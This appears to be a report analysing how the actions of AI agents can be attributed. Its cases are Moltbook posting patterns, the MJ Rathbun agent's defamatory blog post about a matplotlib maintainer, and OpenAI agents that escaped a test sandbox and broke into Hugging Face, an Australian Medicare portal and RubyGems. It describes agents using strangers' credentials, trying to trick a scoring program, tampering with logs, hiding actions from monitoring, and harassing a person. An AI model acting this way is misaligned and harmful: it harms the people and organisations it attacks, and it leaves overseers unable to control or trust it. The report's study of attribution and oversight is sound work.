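| Coefficient of variation | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| Li's class | Autonomous | Human-influenced |

Li classifies only agents with at least five posts, ignoring comments and intervals shorter than a second. Of 55,932 agents over 14 days, 9,838 had posted enough. Li classified 15.3 percent of those as autonomous, 29.9 percent as ambiguous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced. Of all the agents, then, under 3 percent were classified as autonomous and about 10 percent as human-influenced, and most of the rest had posted too little to be classified.

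Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six subjects that had made headlines. The earliest posts on consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts, and the first anti-human post came from an ambiguous one. Li couldn't classify the first accounts to mention secret languages or to use the phrase "my human", which appears in Moltbook's instructions. Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven, and stresses that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify only four of the six originators, and four classifiable accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous ones about 51 percent of the time (0.847⁴).

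### Li's checks

Nobody gave Li a set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted, so the paper tests the method indirectly.

| Check | Result | Support for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional and similar wording | No association with timing | None |
| Type of X account that owns the agent | No association with timing | None |
| Numbered names that suggest batch registration | Weak association with no clear direction | Little |
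| Who posted in the six hours after an outage | 87.7% irregular, against 36.9% overall | Li's main evidence |
| Autonomous share over time | 9.2% around the start of the outage, 47.9% just after it, 39.3% later | Conflicts with the row above |
| Extending the data from 10 to 14 days | Autonomous share fell by 4.7 points before counting new accounts | Labels depend on how long one watches |
| Grouping posts by meaning | Some spam groups came entirely from irregular accounts | Some |
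| Variety within an account's posts | Slightly greater for irregular accounts, the opposite of the prediction | None |
| Moving the thresholds by 0.1 | Patterns held | Shows stability only |
| Removing the four busiest commenters | Main findings held | Shows stability only |

The outage followed the discovery of the exposed database. Moltbook reset every agent's key, so a person had to reconnect each agent. Li takes the 87.7 percent as proof that human-operated agents returned first. That contradicts Li's explanation for the 47.9 percent, which is that scheduled agents needed no reconnecting and resumed before the humans came back. The first agents to return probably had attentive owners, who may or may not have dictated their posts.

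The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. It gives the outage as 44 hours, but its stated start and end are about 68 hours apart. It says in one place that a language model scored every post for naturalness and in another that no such scores exist for the full dataset. Li finished the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

### Automatic agents with irregular timing

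The outage could also have distorted the measure. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for three days before a 68-hour outage and for seven days after it. It would have 60 intervals of four hours and one of 68 hours, which gives a coefficient of 1.61. Li would class it as human-influenced, even though nobody had prompted any of its posts. The paper's description of the calculation mentions no correction for this gap.

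Scheduled check-ins don't guarantee regular posts either, because an agent can read the site and post nothing. If it posts at each check-in with probability *q*, independently of the others, the coefficient is √(1 − *q*), which falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its check-ins. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's data, Moltbook changed the interval from four hours to 30 minutes, so even an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would have changed how often it checked in.

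Missing posts have a similar effect, since losing one post from a four-hourly series leaves an eight-hour gap. The datasets differ a good deal in coverage:

| Source | Period in 2026 | Posts | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Behind the Prompt* | 28 January to 8 February | 370,737 | 46,872 |
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 226,938 | 55,932 |
| Lewis | 27 January to 8 February | 290,251 | About 39,700 |
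| 10a Labs | 28 January to 13 February | 228,684 | About 39,500 |
| *Form Without Function* | 27 January to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 120,811 |

Li describes the posts as the complete public record. But *Behind the Prompt* puts the site's total at about 717,500 posts at the time of its own collection, which would mean Li had less than a third of them.

*Form Without Function* offers the best evidence against reading irregular timing as a sign of a human. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of the 40 days it covers, 99 had irregular timing, yet they were plainly automated, working in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. The timing measure included comments, which Li leaves out, so the result doesn't directly refute Li's figures, but it shows that scripts can easily produce a high coefficient.

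A low coefficient is better evidence of automation, but a person may still have ordered what the automation posts. For example, four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's early data, and when two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li takes this precise timing as a sign that a human was running a script.

### Do the two papers conflict?

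Li's timing evidence concerns when a person intervened. The conjecture in *Behind the Prompt* concerns what the private instructions said, including those written before anyone began watching. The two can vary independently:

| How the post came about | Likely timing | Li's class | Did a person ask for this post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file says "be curious", and the agent posts at nearly every check-in | Regular | Autonomous | No |
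| The file orders an advertisement at every check-in | Regular | Autonomous | Yes |
| The file says "be curious", and the agent posts in bursts when the site is busy | Irregular | Human-influenced | No |
| The owner types a request whenever she thinks of one | Irregular | Human-influenced | Yes |
| The owner writes the posts and schedules one every four hours | Regular | Autonomous | Yes |

Li argues that a regular rhythm is hard to fake because it takes sustained effort, but any computer can run a task every four hours. Li accepts in the paper's list of limitations that operators could schedule their prompts.

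The evidence in the two papers is therefore compatible, but their conclusions conflict. Li writes that a human prompted an agent to post about consciousness, which goes well beyond what the timing of an account's posts can establish. The coefficient describes the whole account, so one dictated post among 49 automatic ones would barely change it. Zerhoudi and colleagues' claim that more data or better classifiers can't resolve the uncertainty is better supported, and they accept that timing can provide partial evidence. Several weeks of complete timestamps, corrected for outages and schedule changes, would be decent evidence of whether somebody was prompting an account by hand, but almost no evidence of its standing instructions.

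### Disclosures that would break the argument

The impossibility argument depends on the instructions being private. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that platforms could partly solve the problem by disclosing agents' prompts. Publishing SOUL.md alone wouldn't be enough, because an owner could leave it bland and send the real orders in a chat message. To attribute a post, an outsider would need:

- every instruction file in force when the agent wrote the post, including the platform's, with a record of who made each change
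- the messages that the owner sent to the agent
- the agent's memory and the posts it had just read
- proof that the post came from the agent's harness and not from someone else with its key

The records also have to be complete, and the owner's word is weak evidence that they are. She could publish a fingerprint of her files in advance and reveal the files in a dispute. That would prove that the files existed when she published the fingerprint, but not that the agent used them or that she sent nothing else. A hosting company that ran the agent and logged everything the model received would be a better source, though its log could still miss a preference that the owner had trained into the model.

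Identifying the owner is easier, but it shows only whose agent it was. Moltbook can link an agent to a person's X account, a step that *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes as optional. Li found that 31 percent of the linked accounts had no followers, so many may have been disposable. When the operator is anonymous, as with the agent MJ Rathbun, investigators may start without a name or the files.

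Full disclosure would make *z*ₚ easy to determine when a file specifies a post, but it would help less when the instructions are broad. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gives the rules for one test agent, which grant it "FULL autonomy" on Moltbook and direct it to express opinions and start conversations. If that agent insulted someone, its operator could fairly say that nobody had asked for the insult, and the target could fairly respond that the operator had told an unsupervised agent to express opinions.

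With the same model and records, researchers could rerun the agent many times, with and without an instruction, and count how often a similar post appeared. This would estimate the fraction missing from the odds calculation. They would have to restore the agent's memory and feed as they were on the day of the post, because *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents' posts drift from their stated personas as they interact with others. If the insult appeared five times as often with the instruction as without it, that would be good evidence that the instruction contributed to it, though not that the operator wanted it.

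## The MJ Rathbun blog post and its anonymous operator

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. As on Moltbook, outsiders could read the post but not the agent's instructions. Unlike on Moltbook, the post targeted a real person, and someone who claimed to run the agent later gave an account of what happened. Most of the public evidence comes from Shambaugh's own four-part investigation, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on The Shamblog.

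### The rejected code and the reply

The agent ran on OpenClaw and used an account on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. It proposed a small change that, by its own measurement, cut the time for one operation by 36 percent. Shambaugh closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the change, and the maintainers had reserved this task for newcomers.

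The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh wrote in his first post, copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent's post accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition, used personal information from elsewhere on the web, and presented invented details as fact. A second post on the agent's blog, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the commands used, including a search of Shambaugh's past contributions labelled "Research the target".

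A third post, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, was an apology that described the response as "personal and unfair". The attack stayed online and persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated in his second post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent.

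The timeline below separates documented events from claims and inferences. It draws on Shambaugh's posts, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, Willison's *12th February 2026* (2026), and Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026). Longterm Wiki calls for some caution because it misdescribes the apology as advice on drawing charts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
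| 31 January | Somebody creates the agent's GitHub account | Documented, but not who did it |
| 10 February | The agent submits its code and Shambaugh rejects it | Documented |
| 10 to 13 February | The account is active for 59 hours without a long break | Documented. That nobody was steering it is inferred |
| 11 February | The attack appears about 8 hours into that stretch, followed by the other two posts | Documented. The reasons given in the posts are self-reported |
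| 12 February | Shambaugh publishes his first post | Documented |
| The following week | Still without an owner for the agent, he asks for the history of its personality file | Documented |
| About 17 February | The operator comes forward anonymously on the agent's blog | The post is documented, its contents are self-reported, and the date is inferred from Shambaugh's count of six days |
| Soon afterwards | Shambaugh asks for a shutdown, and the account goes quiet | Documented. That the operator stopped it is inferred |

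### The operator's account

The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said that OpenClaw ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. By this account, the agent set its own scheduled reminders to find projects, fix bugs, submit the fixes and answer comments. The operator also told it to blog often, which let the operator follow its work without receiving messages.

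When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was, in effect, bringing some decisions to the operator, who told it to stop asking.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the denial, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", is literally an admission, but the operator probably left out a "not", since the statements before and after it are denials. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports the line as a denial, along with an apology that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

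Each part of the arrangement affected both safety and tracing:

| Choice | Effect on safety | Effect on tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Protected the operator's data, but not other people, because the agent could still publish | Left the fullest logs on a machine the operator could erase |
| Separate accounts | Kept the agent from acting under the operator's own logins | Showed which agent acted and hid the person behind it |
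| Several model providers | Left each provider less able to notice a pattern of bad behaviour | Split the logs and left it unclear which model wrote the attack |
| Little supervision | Let posts go public without anyone reading them | Produced few human messages, so a complete log would be quick to check |

Microsoft's separate Windows accounts for agents help an administrator who already knows whose computer it is. Shambaugh had no such administrator to ask. Separating an agent's account from its operator's is good practice inside a company, but here it left him with only the name MJ Rathbun, borrowed from a zoologist who studied crabs and died in 1943.

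The precautions were a sensible way to protect the operator from the agent, but they did little to protect anyone else. Requiring a person to read each blog post before publication would have protected Shambaugh, and would have taken a few minutes a day.

### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave each a probability:

| Explanation | His odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it | 75% |
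| The operator ordered it, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% |

These are judgements, not calculated figures. He splits the first explanation by whether the operator wrote a combative personality file or the agent made the file combative through its own edits. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two and doesn't give separate odds for them.

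The activity times are strong evidence against the last explanation. Shambaugh's plot of the GitHub data, described in his third post on The Shamblog, shows the account working at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent also researched him and wrote back-to-back posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have by hand.

Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook activity as evidence for a human impostor. This appears to be Li's figure for the share of active accounts with irregular timing. Irregular timing doesn't show that anybody was posing, so even a 5 percent chance of a human impostor may be too high.

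Choosing between the first two explanations is much harder. The operator could have sent a message at any time in those 59 hours. Longterm Wiki puts the gap between the rejection and the attack at 30 to 40 minutes, which is too short for a person to do the research but long enough to type "write about him on the blog". GitHub's public record would look the same either way. When *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to the story, a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

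Shambaugh also compared writing styles. The agent's posts have the headings, lists and dashes typical of AI text. The operator's post has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, as if someone had pasted it from a word processor. These differences are decent evidence that the agent's and operator's posts had different authors, but they have little bearing on whether the operator gave the agent an order.

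The operator published SOUL.md, the agent's personality file, and a later post by the agent contained the same text apart from some missing lines at the end. Shambaugh counts the match in favour of the first explanation. But the operator had access to the agent's files and its blog, so the second copy isn't independent evidence. OpenClaw uses seven such files, according to Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, and an order to retaliate could have been in any of them. The agent's post included more of its configuration, though Shambaugh warns that it may be incomplete or inaccurate.

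The agent's own statements are even weaker evidence. According to one comment from its account, the operator's guidance came after the incident. This fits the operator's story, but the same comment also included the claim that the agent had deployed itself. Shambaugh gives the comment little weight.

A troll would have had little reason to expect the post to spread, and the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it. But the operator is anonymous, waited six days, and has a strong reason to play down their part. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, but Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. His ratio of nearly four to one seems reasonable, though it depends largely on motive and on the word of a person he can't identify.

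Shambaugh thinks that whether someone ordered the attack matters less than people suppose, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is mostly right for the person attacked, but the distinction matters a good deal for prevention, since a review step would stop an agent that attacks someone without being told to, but not an operator who wants the attack.

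### The three questions, if the operator told the truth

If the operator neither ordered the post nor read it, it is fairly clear that the software that acted was the OpenClaw agent behind the GitHub account, although the model that wrote the words remains unknown.

The agent acted on the authority of its operator, who had provided the accounts, told it to set up the blog, and left it to publish there. Shambaugh therefore knew what role the responsible person had played, but not who that person was.

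It is harder to tell whether an instruction called for the action. The operator had asked the agent to respond to comments and to document its GitHub activity on the blog, so a post about the rejected code was within its job. Nobody had asked it to speculate about a volunteer's insecurities, and the operator's rules included "Don't be an asshole". If this version of events is right, the instructions called for a reply but left its content to the agent.

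### Standing instructions in the personality file

If the operator ordered the attack, the rest of the analysis is simple, because the agent carried out a person's decision. A personality file, however, can make an act more likely even if it contains no instruction to do it.

This file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and had instructions not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", to have strong opinions, to push back, and to support free speech. An agent following those lines could easily treat a routine rejection as bullying, and this agent had a blog where it could push back. The rule against being an asshole was only a sentence in the same file, and nothing in the reported set-up checked whether a post complied with it.

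Still, the file contains no order to attack people and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Shambaugh quotes a blogger who calls it "a very tame configuration". The link between the file and the attack also looks more obvious in hindsight than it would have beforehand. Other projects flagged the account too, but Shambaugh reports no other attack. The file probably made an attack more likely, but measuring how much would require rerunning the agent with and without the combative lines.

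It is also uncertain who wrote them. The agent's explanation was "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared or changed. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and may have been influenced by something there. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "1st ammendment", while others resemble AI writing.

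If the agent edited the file itself, that would weaken the case that the operator intended this character, but the operator would still be responsible for running an agent that could rewrite its own character and publish without review. The file included an instruction to notify the user of any change, so the operator was warned if the agent followed it. Even without a notification, the operator could have read the file in about a minute.

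### Six more days

We can judge the operator's decision to leave the agent running without knowing who wrote the attack. The operator says the agent reported the negative feedback after it had linked to its post, and that they replied "you should act more professional". They didn't explain why the agent stayed active for six days after the attack. Shambaugh guesses they were too interested in the experiment to end it.

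In the comment where it claimed to have deployed itself, the agent also asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". The operator could have switched off the virtual machine, revoked the agent's access to GitHub, or deleted the post. GitHub could have suspended the account, and a model provider could have cut off its own service, but only the operator could easily stop the whole agent.

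The agent kept submitting code during those six days, apparently without attacking anyone else. The operator is therefore responsible for leaving the attack online and risking another, but not for harm to a second person. The delay is poor evidence that the operator had ordered the first post, because someone who hadn't ordered it might also have waited six days out of embarrassment.

### Records that could have settled it

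Several parties probably held part of the evidence, at least for a time:

| Record | Likely holder | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's session log and the operator's messages | The operator, and perhaps a messaging service | Whether anyone ordered or approved the post |
| Dated copies of SOUL.md and the other files | The operator, if they kept any | Who wrote the combative lines, and which were in force on 11 February |
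| Requests to the models and their replies | Each model provider, until it deletes them | What the model had received when it wrote the attack |
| Logins and connection addresses | GitHub | Whether someone used the account by hand, and perhaps who |
| Registration details for the agent's email and web domain | The email provider and the domain registrar | Who the operator is |

The model request that produced the attack might have been enough to show what instructions the agent had been given. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends it the instructions and recent conversation each time. This request would probably have included SOUL.md as it stood that night and any recent order from the operator. A single provider received it, but the public record doesn't show which one. Without the operator's log, an investigator would have to ask every provider that might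 have received it.

Even that request could mislead an investigator. If the operator had given an order days earlier, while the agent was using another company's model, the order might survive only as a line in the memory file. The provider whose model the agent used during the attack would see that line but not where it came from, and the provider that had received the order would never see the attack. An investigator would need both providers' records and a way to match them, such as the shared identifier that a good audit record contains.

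Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the person controlled the account, but not that their story was true. He later asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. He had also found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, because he didn't think a witch hunt would help. With a name, he could have held someone responsible, but he would still have needed the logs to find out what that person had told the agent to do.

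## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into computers belonging to the Australian government and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked for either break-in. Whoever ran MJ Rathbun knew whose agent had written the attack on Shambaugh, but OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible for the break-ins. It took OpenAI nine days to find out in one case and up to eight weeks in the other.

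### A security test that spread to Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They ran without the usual safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. Most of what followed was the work of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

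The instruction called for hacking only the targets in the test. After some agents reached the internet, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold datasets or solutions that would help them. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in public and used them to get in. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers (the processes that handle datasets), obtained internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

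Accounts of the agents' goal differ slightly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents wanted answers that would let them pass the test, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a better score, and damage to Hugging Face was a side effect.

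### How two companies found the same intruder

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal server fails, responders find that an intruder has administrator control of it and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
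| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare credentials, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably the intruder |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that "an autonomous AI agent system" carried out from start to finish. Within days, the company had identified the kind of software but not whose it was.

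The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI, that attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, responders examined an account at a third company where the agents had been storing files. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail, because OpenAI learned that it was the source of the break-in by asking for a routine precaution.

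Matching credentials were not quite proof, because some of the credentials the agents used were public and two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account, and all three were very unlikely to match by coincidence. Hugging Face's evidence alone was ambiguous, since a server name in an intruder's traces might belong to another victim. OpenAI had the agents' files but hadn't connected them with the news. Either company might have taken much longer to trace the intrusion without the other's records, and OpenAI might not have looked when it did if the agents hadn't also attacked OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

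The credentials belonged to Hugging Face users who had nothing to do with the test. If a log had listed only account names, anyone who relied on it to answer the second question about attribution (whose authority the software used) would have wrongly identified those users.

### Warnings and outside review

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The dates support this conclusion. Responders knew by 27 June that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal server to exchange messages, and by 5 July they knew that somebody had taken control of it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, and it accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

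At OpenAI's request, two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. The messages are good evidence of the agents' purpose, because the agents wrote them to get help from each other and not to justify themselves to a person. But the agents also tried to tamper with logs while trying to fool the scoring program, so an investigator should prefer records that the agents could not change.

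Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The review is therefore good independent evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warnings and how it handled them.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. It replayed the July activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so a real escape in September is better evidence. The monitoring flagged that escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes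 later.

In October, METR and Redwood reported that agents could have used one weakness in OpenAI's internal systems to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### The Medicare statistics portal

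The Australian case is a clearer example of an agent doing something its instruction did not call for. An internal OpenAI agent had the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

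In its later email to the government, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The agent had needed no account or password, so it did not use anyone's authority. Even a perfect record of logins would have contained no trace of it.

The government didn't notice. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to establish why its systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found it by going back over what it described as billions of agent evaluation and training runs, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. That was up to 54 days after the break-in. (The documents give only the latest possible date, so somebody at OpenAI may have known earlier.)

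The government heard nothing for another 29 days:

1. At 2:42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
2. Almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email during a daily check of that inbox.
3. On 15 September they confirmed that the flaw was real.
4. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

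Only the first 54 days can count as a delay in attribution. By 12 August OpenAI knew which software had acted and had a record of its task, but it still had to tell the server's owner. OpenAI later admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. OpenAI is in a good position to know because it holds the agent's records, but it is also the company responsible. Services Australia also had to start checking its own systems nearly three months after the event.

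### RubyGems, where outsiders found the source

In a third case, outside researchers named OpenAI before it had said anything. RubyGems is a public library where programmers share packages of code in the Ruby language. On 11 and 12 May 2026 it received a flood of more than 2,000 packages, some of them malicious, and the maintainers closed registration for new users for four days. The packages collected publicly available documents from the websites of British local councils. Security companies couldn't work out the motive.

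Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) argued in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents was responsible. They analyzed only the published packages and had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning. They also found attempts to steal RubyGems users' access keys but couldn't tell whether any had succeeded.

Their evidence varies considerably in strength. A detection program classed some of the packages as fully AI-generated, which suggests that an agent wrote them but doesn't show whose agent it was. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed it as their author. This is stronger evidence, but anyone could have used that label, and a prankster or a rival might have had reason to.

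The best evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems packages is the similarity to another incident, in which the agents took over a little-known German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters published the story. The RubyGems packages targeted the same kind of file as the wiki agents and fetched it in the same way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, 49 of the files were identical. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also finds this similarity the most convincing evidence. An impostor in May would have had to copy the behavior of agents that the public first heard about in September.

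*OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI was looking into the claim. OpenAI has since confirmed the inference that its agents were involved, saying that they used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The statement, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, doesn't mention the attempts to steal keys. OpenAI said that it would continue to investigate as part of a wider review, which by late October had led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

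Kitts and colleagues understood that OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the attack. Willison sees two possible explanations, both of which he considers bad. OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its own logs or had found it and kept quiet. The Medicare documents make a third explanation plausible, that one team at OpenAI could have known about the attack while the company took weeks to tell anyone outside.

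| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Exploit flaws in test targets | Research medical spending | Apparently, retrieve public documents |
| Who noticed the act | Hugging Face | OpenAI | The RubyGems maintainers |
| Who identified the source | OpenAI, with Hugging Face | OpenAI | Outside researchers, then confirmed by OpenAI |
| Records that identified it | Credentials, a server name and a storage account known to both companies | OpenAI's records of past runs | Public packages, compared with the German wiki |
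| Time from act to source | 9 days | Up to 54 days | 4 months |
| When the victim learned the source | 20 July | 10 September, in an email its staff read the next day | Apparently from the researchers, by 11 September |

Attribution was quickest where both the victim and the operator were already investigating. The four months in the RubyGems case also show that outsiders can do a lot with public traces when an agent leaves enough of them. In that case, observers had thousands of packages to compare and a second incident whose source OpenAI had confirmed, while the single post on Moltbook gave observers almost nothing to compare.

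### Ordinary tasks that ended in intrusions

OpenAI's technical report describes several cases from May in which agents hacked during tasks unrelated to security.

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. After trying for a long time to find a solution, the agent tried and failed to compromise the internal server that supplied it with software. Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on the same server asking any other agent that found the file to upload it.

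On 13 May a third agent, which did have some internet access, needed the same protein file for a harmless scientific task. When public searches failed, it used someone else's access token to try to find the file on Hugging Face. This happened two months before the break-in that made the news.

In these cases and the Medicare one, the agent needed information it couldn't get by permitted means. A person would normally report that the file was missing. The agents carried on, and the further they went, the less their actions related to the instruction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July acts as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That seems right if the goals are those of the people who set the tasks. But an agent that looks only at whether the spreadsheet is complete could treat a stranger's token as another way to complete it.

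These incidents don't show how often agents misbehave. Investigators looked for bad cases among billions of runs, so the fraction could be tiny. The models were also research versions without the safeguards that customers get, and OpenAI had trained one of them for persistence. But Claude also went beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted when they used it for everyday work, so the problem isn't confined to research models. Even a tiny fraction of billions of runs amounts to many incidents, and 100 or more organisations have been notified.

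Most of these cases would have been easy to catch with a check that compares each action with the task. Even read broadly, "research medical spending" doesn't cover creating a file on a government server. The plumber's invoice is much harder to catch because the forged payment closely resembles the one the user wanted.

### Why intent is a poor test

Laws against hacking usually require intent, as the American statute in the Perplexity case does. The Ninth Circuit treated Comet's Assistant as its user's tool, but the model at Hugging Face had no outside user. OpenAI developed the model, ran it and set the task. The employees who started the test intended to measure a model in a closed environment.

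If the agent is only a tool, it can't supply the intent, and no person had it. So although the break-in took days of purposeful work, there may be nobody whose state of mind fits the offence. Intent also becomes harder to attribute to anyone as agents become more autonomous, because a company that directs each step of an attack clearly intends it, while one that sets a vague goal and stops watching does not.

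That is a reason to apply the criminal law carefully while keeping its requirement of intent. Without that requirement, a researcher could be prosecuted because her agent used unlawful means to answer a harmless question. Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, fits most of these cases better. The early warnings matter a great deal under that test. When OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, its staff had known for ten days that agents in such a test were using an internal server in ways nobody had planned, and for two days that the server had been under an intruder's control. An escape was foreseeable by then. The case for negligence is weaker for the Medicare break-in on 18 June, although an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May.

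A negligence claim also raises difficulties over damages. Hugging Face can presumably calculate what it had to spend on repairing its systems, but Services Australia lost some confidential program files and a lot of staff time, which may be hard to quantify as damages.

### Developer, deploying business or user

With a commercial product, different parties would hold the roles that OpenAI combined. Suppose a health consultancy sets up an agent for its staff, an analyst asks it for a report on medical spending, and the agent breaks into the same Medicare portal.

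One reason to hold the developer responsible is that it shaped the behaviour that did the harm. The consultancy can't see whether training made the model too persistent, and can't retrain it. The developer can also correct the fault for every customer at once, and it may be the only party with enough records to notice a pattern. But a developer doesn't control how each customer sets up the agent. If it had to pay for every misuse of a general tool, it might restrict the tool heavily or stop offering it to small firms. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download couldn't monitor the agent or switch it off.

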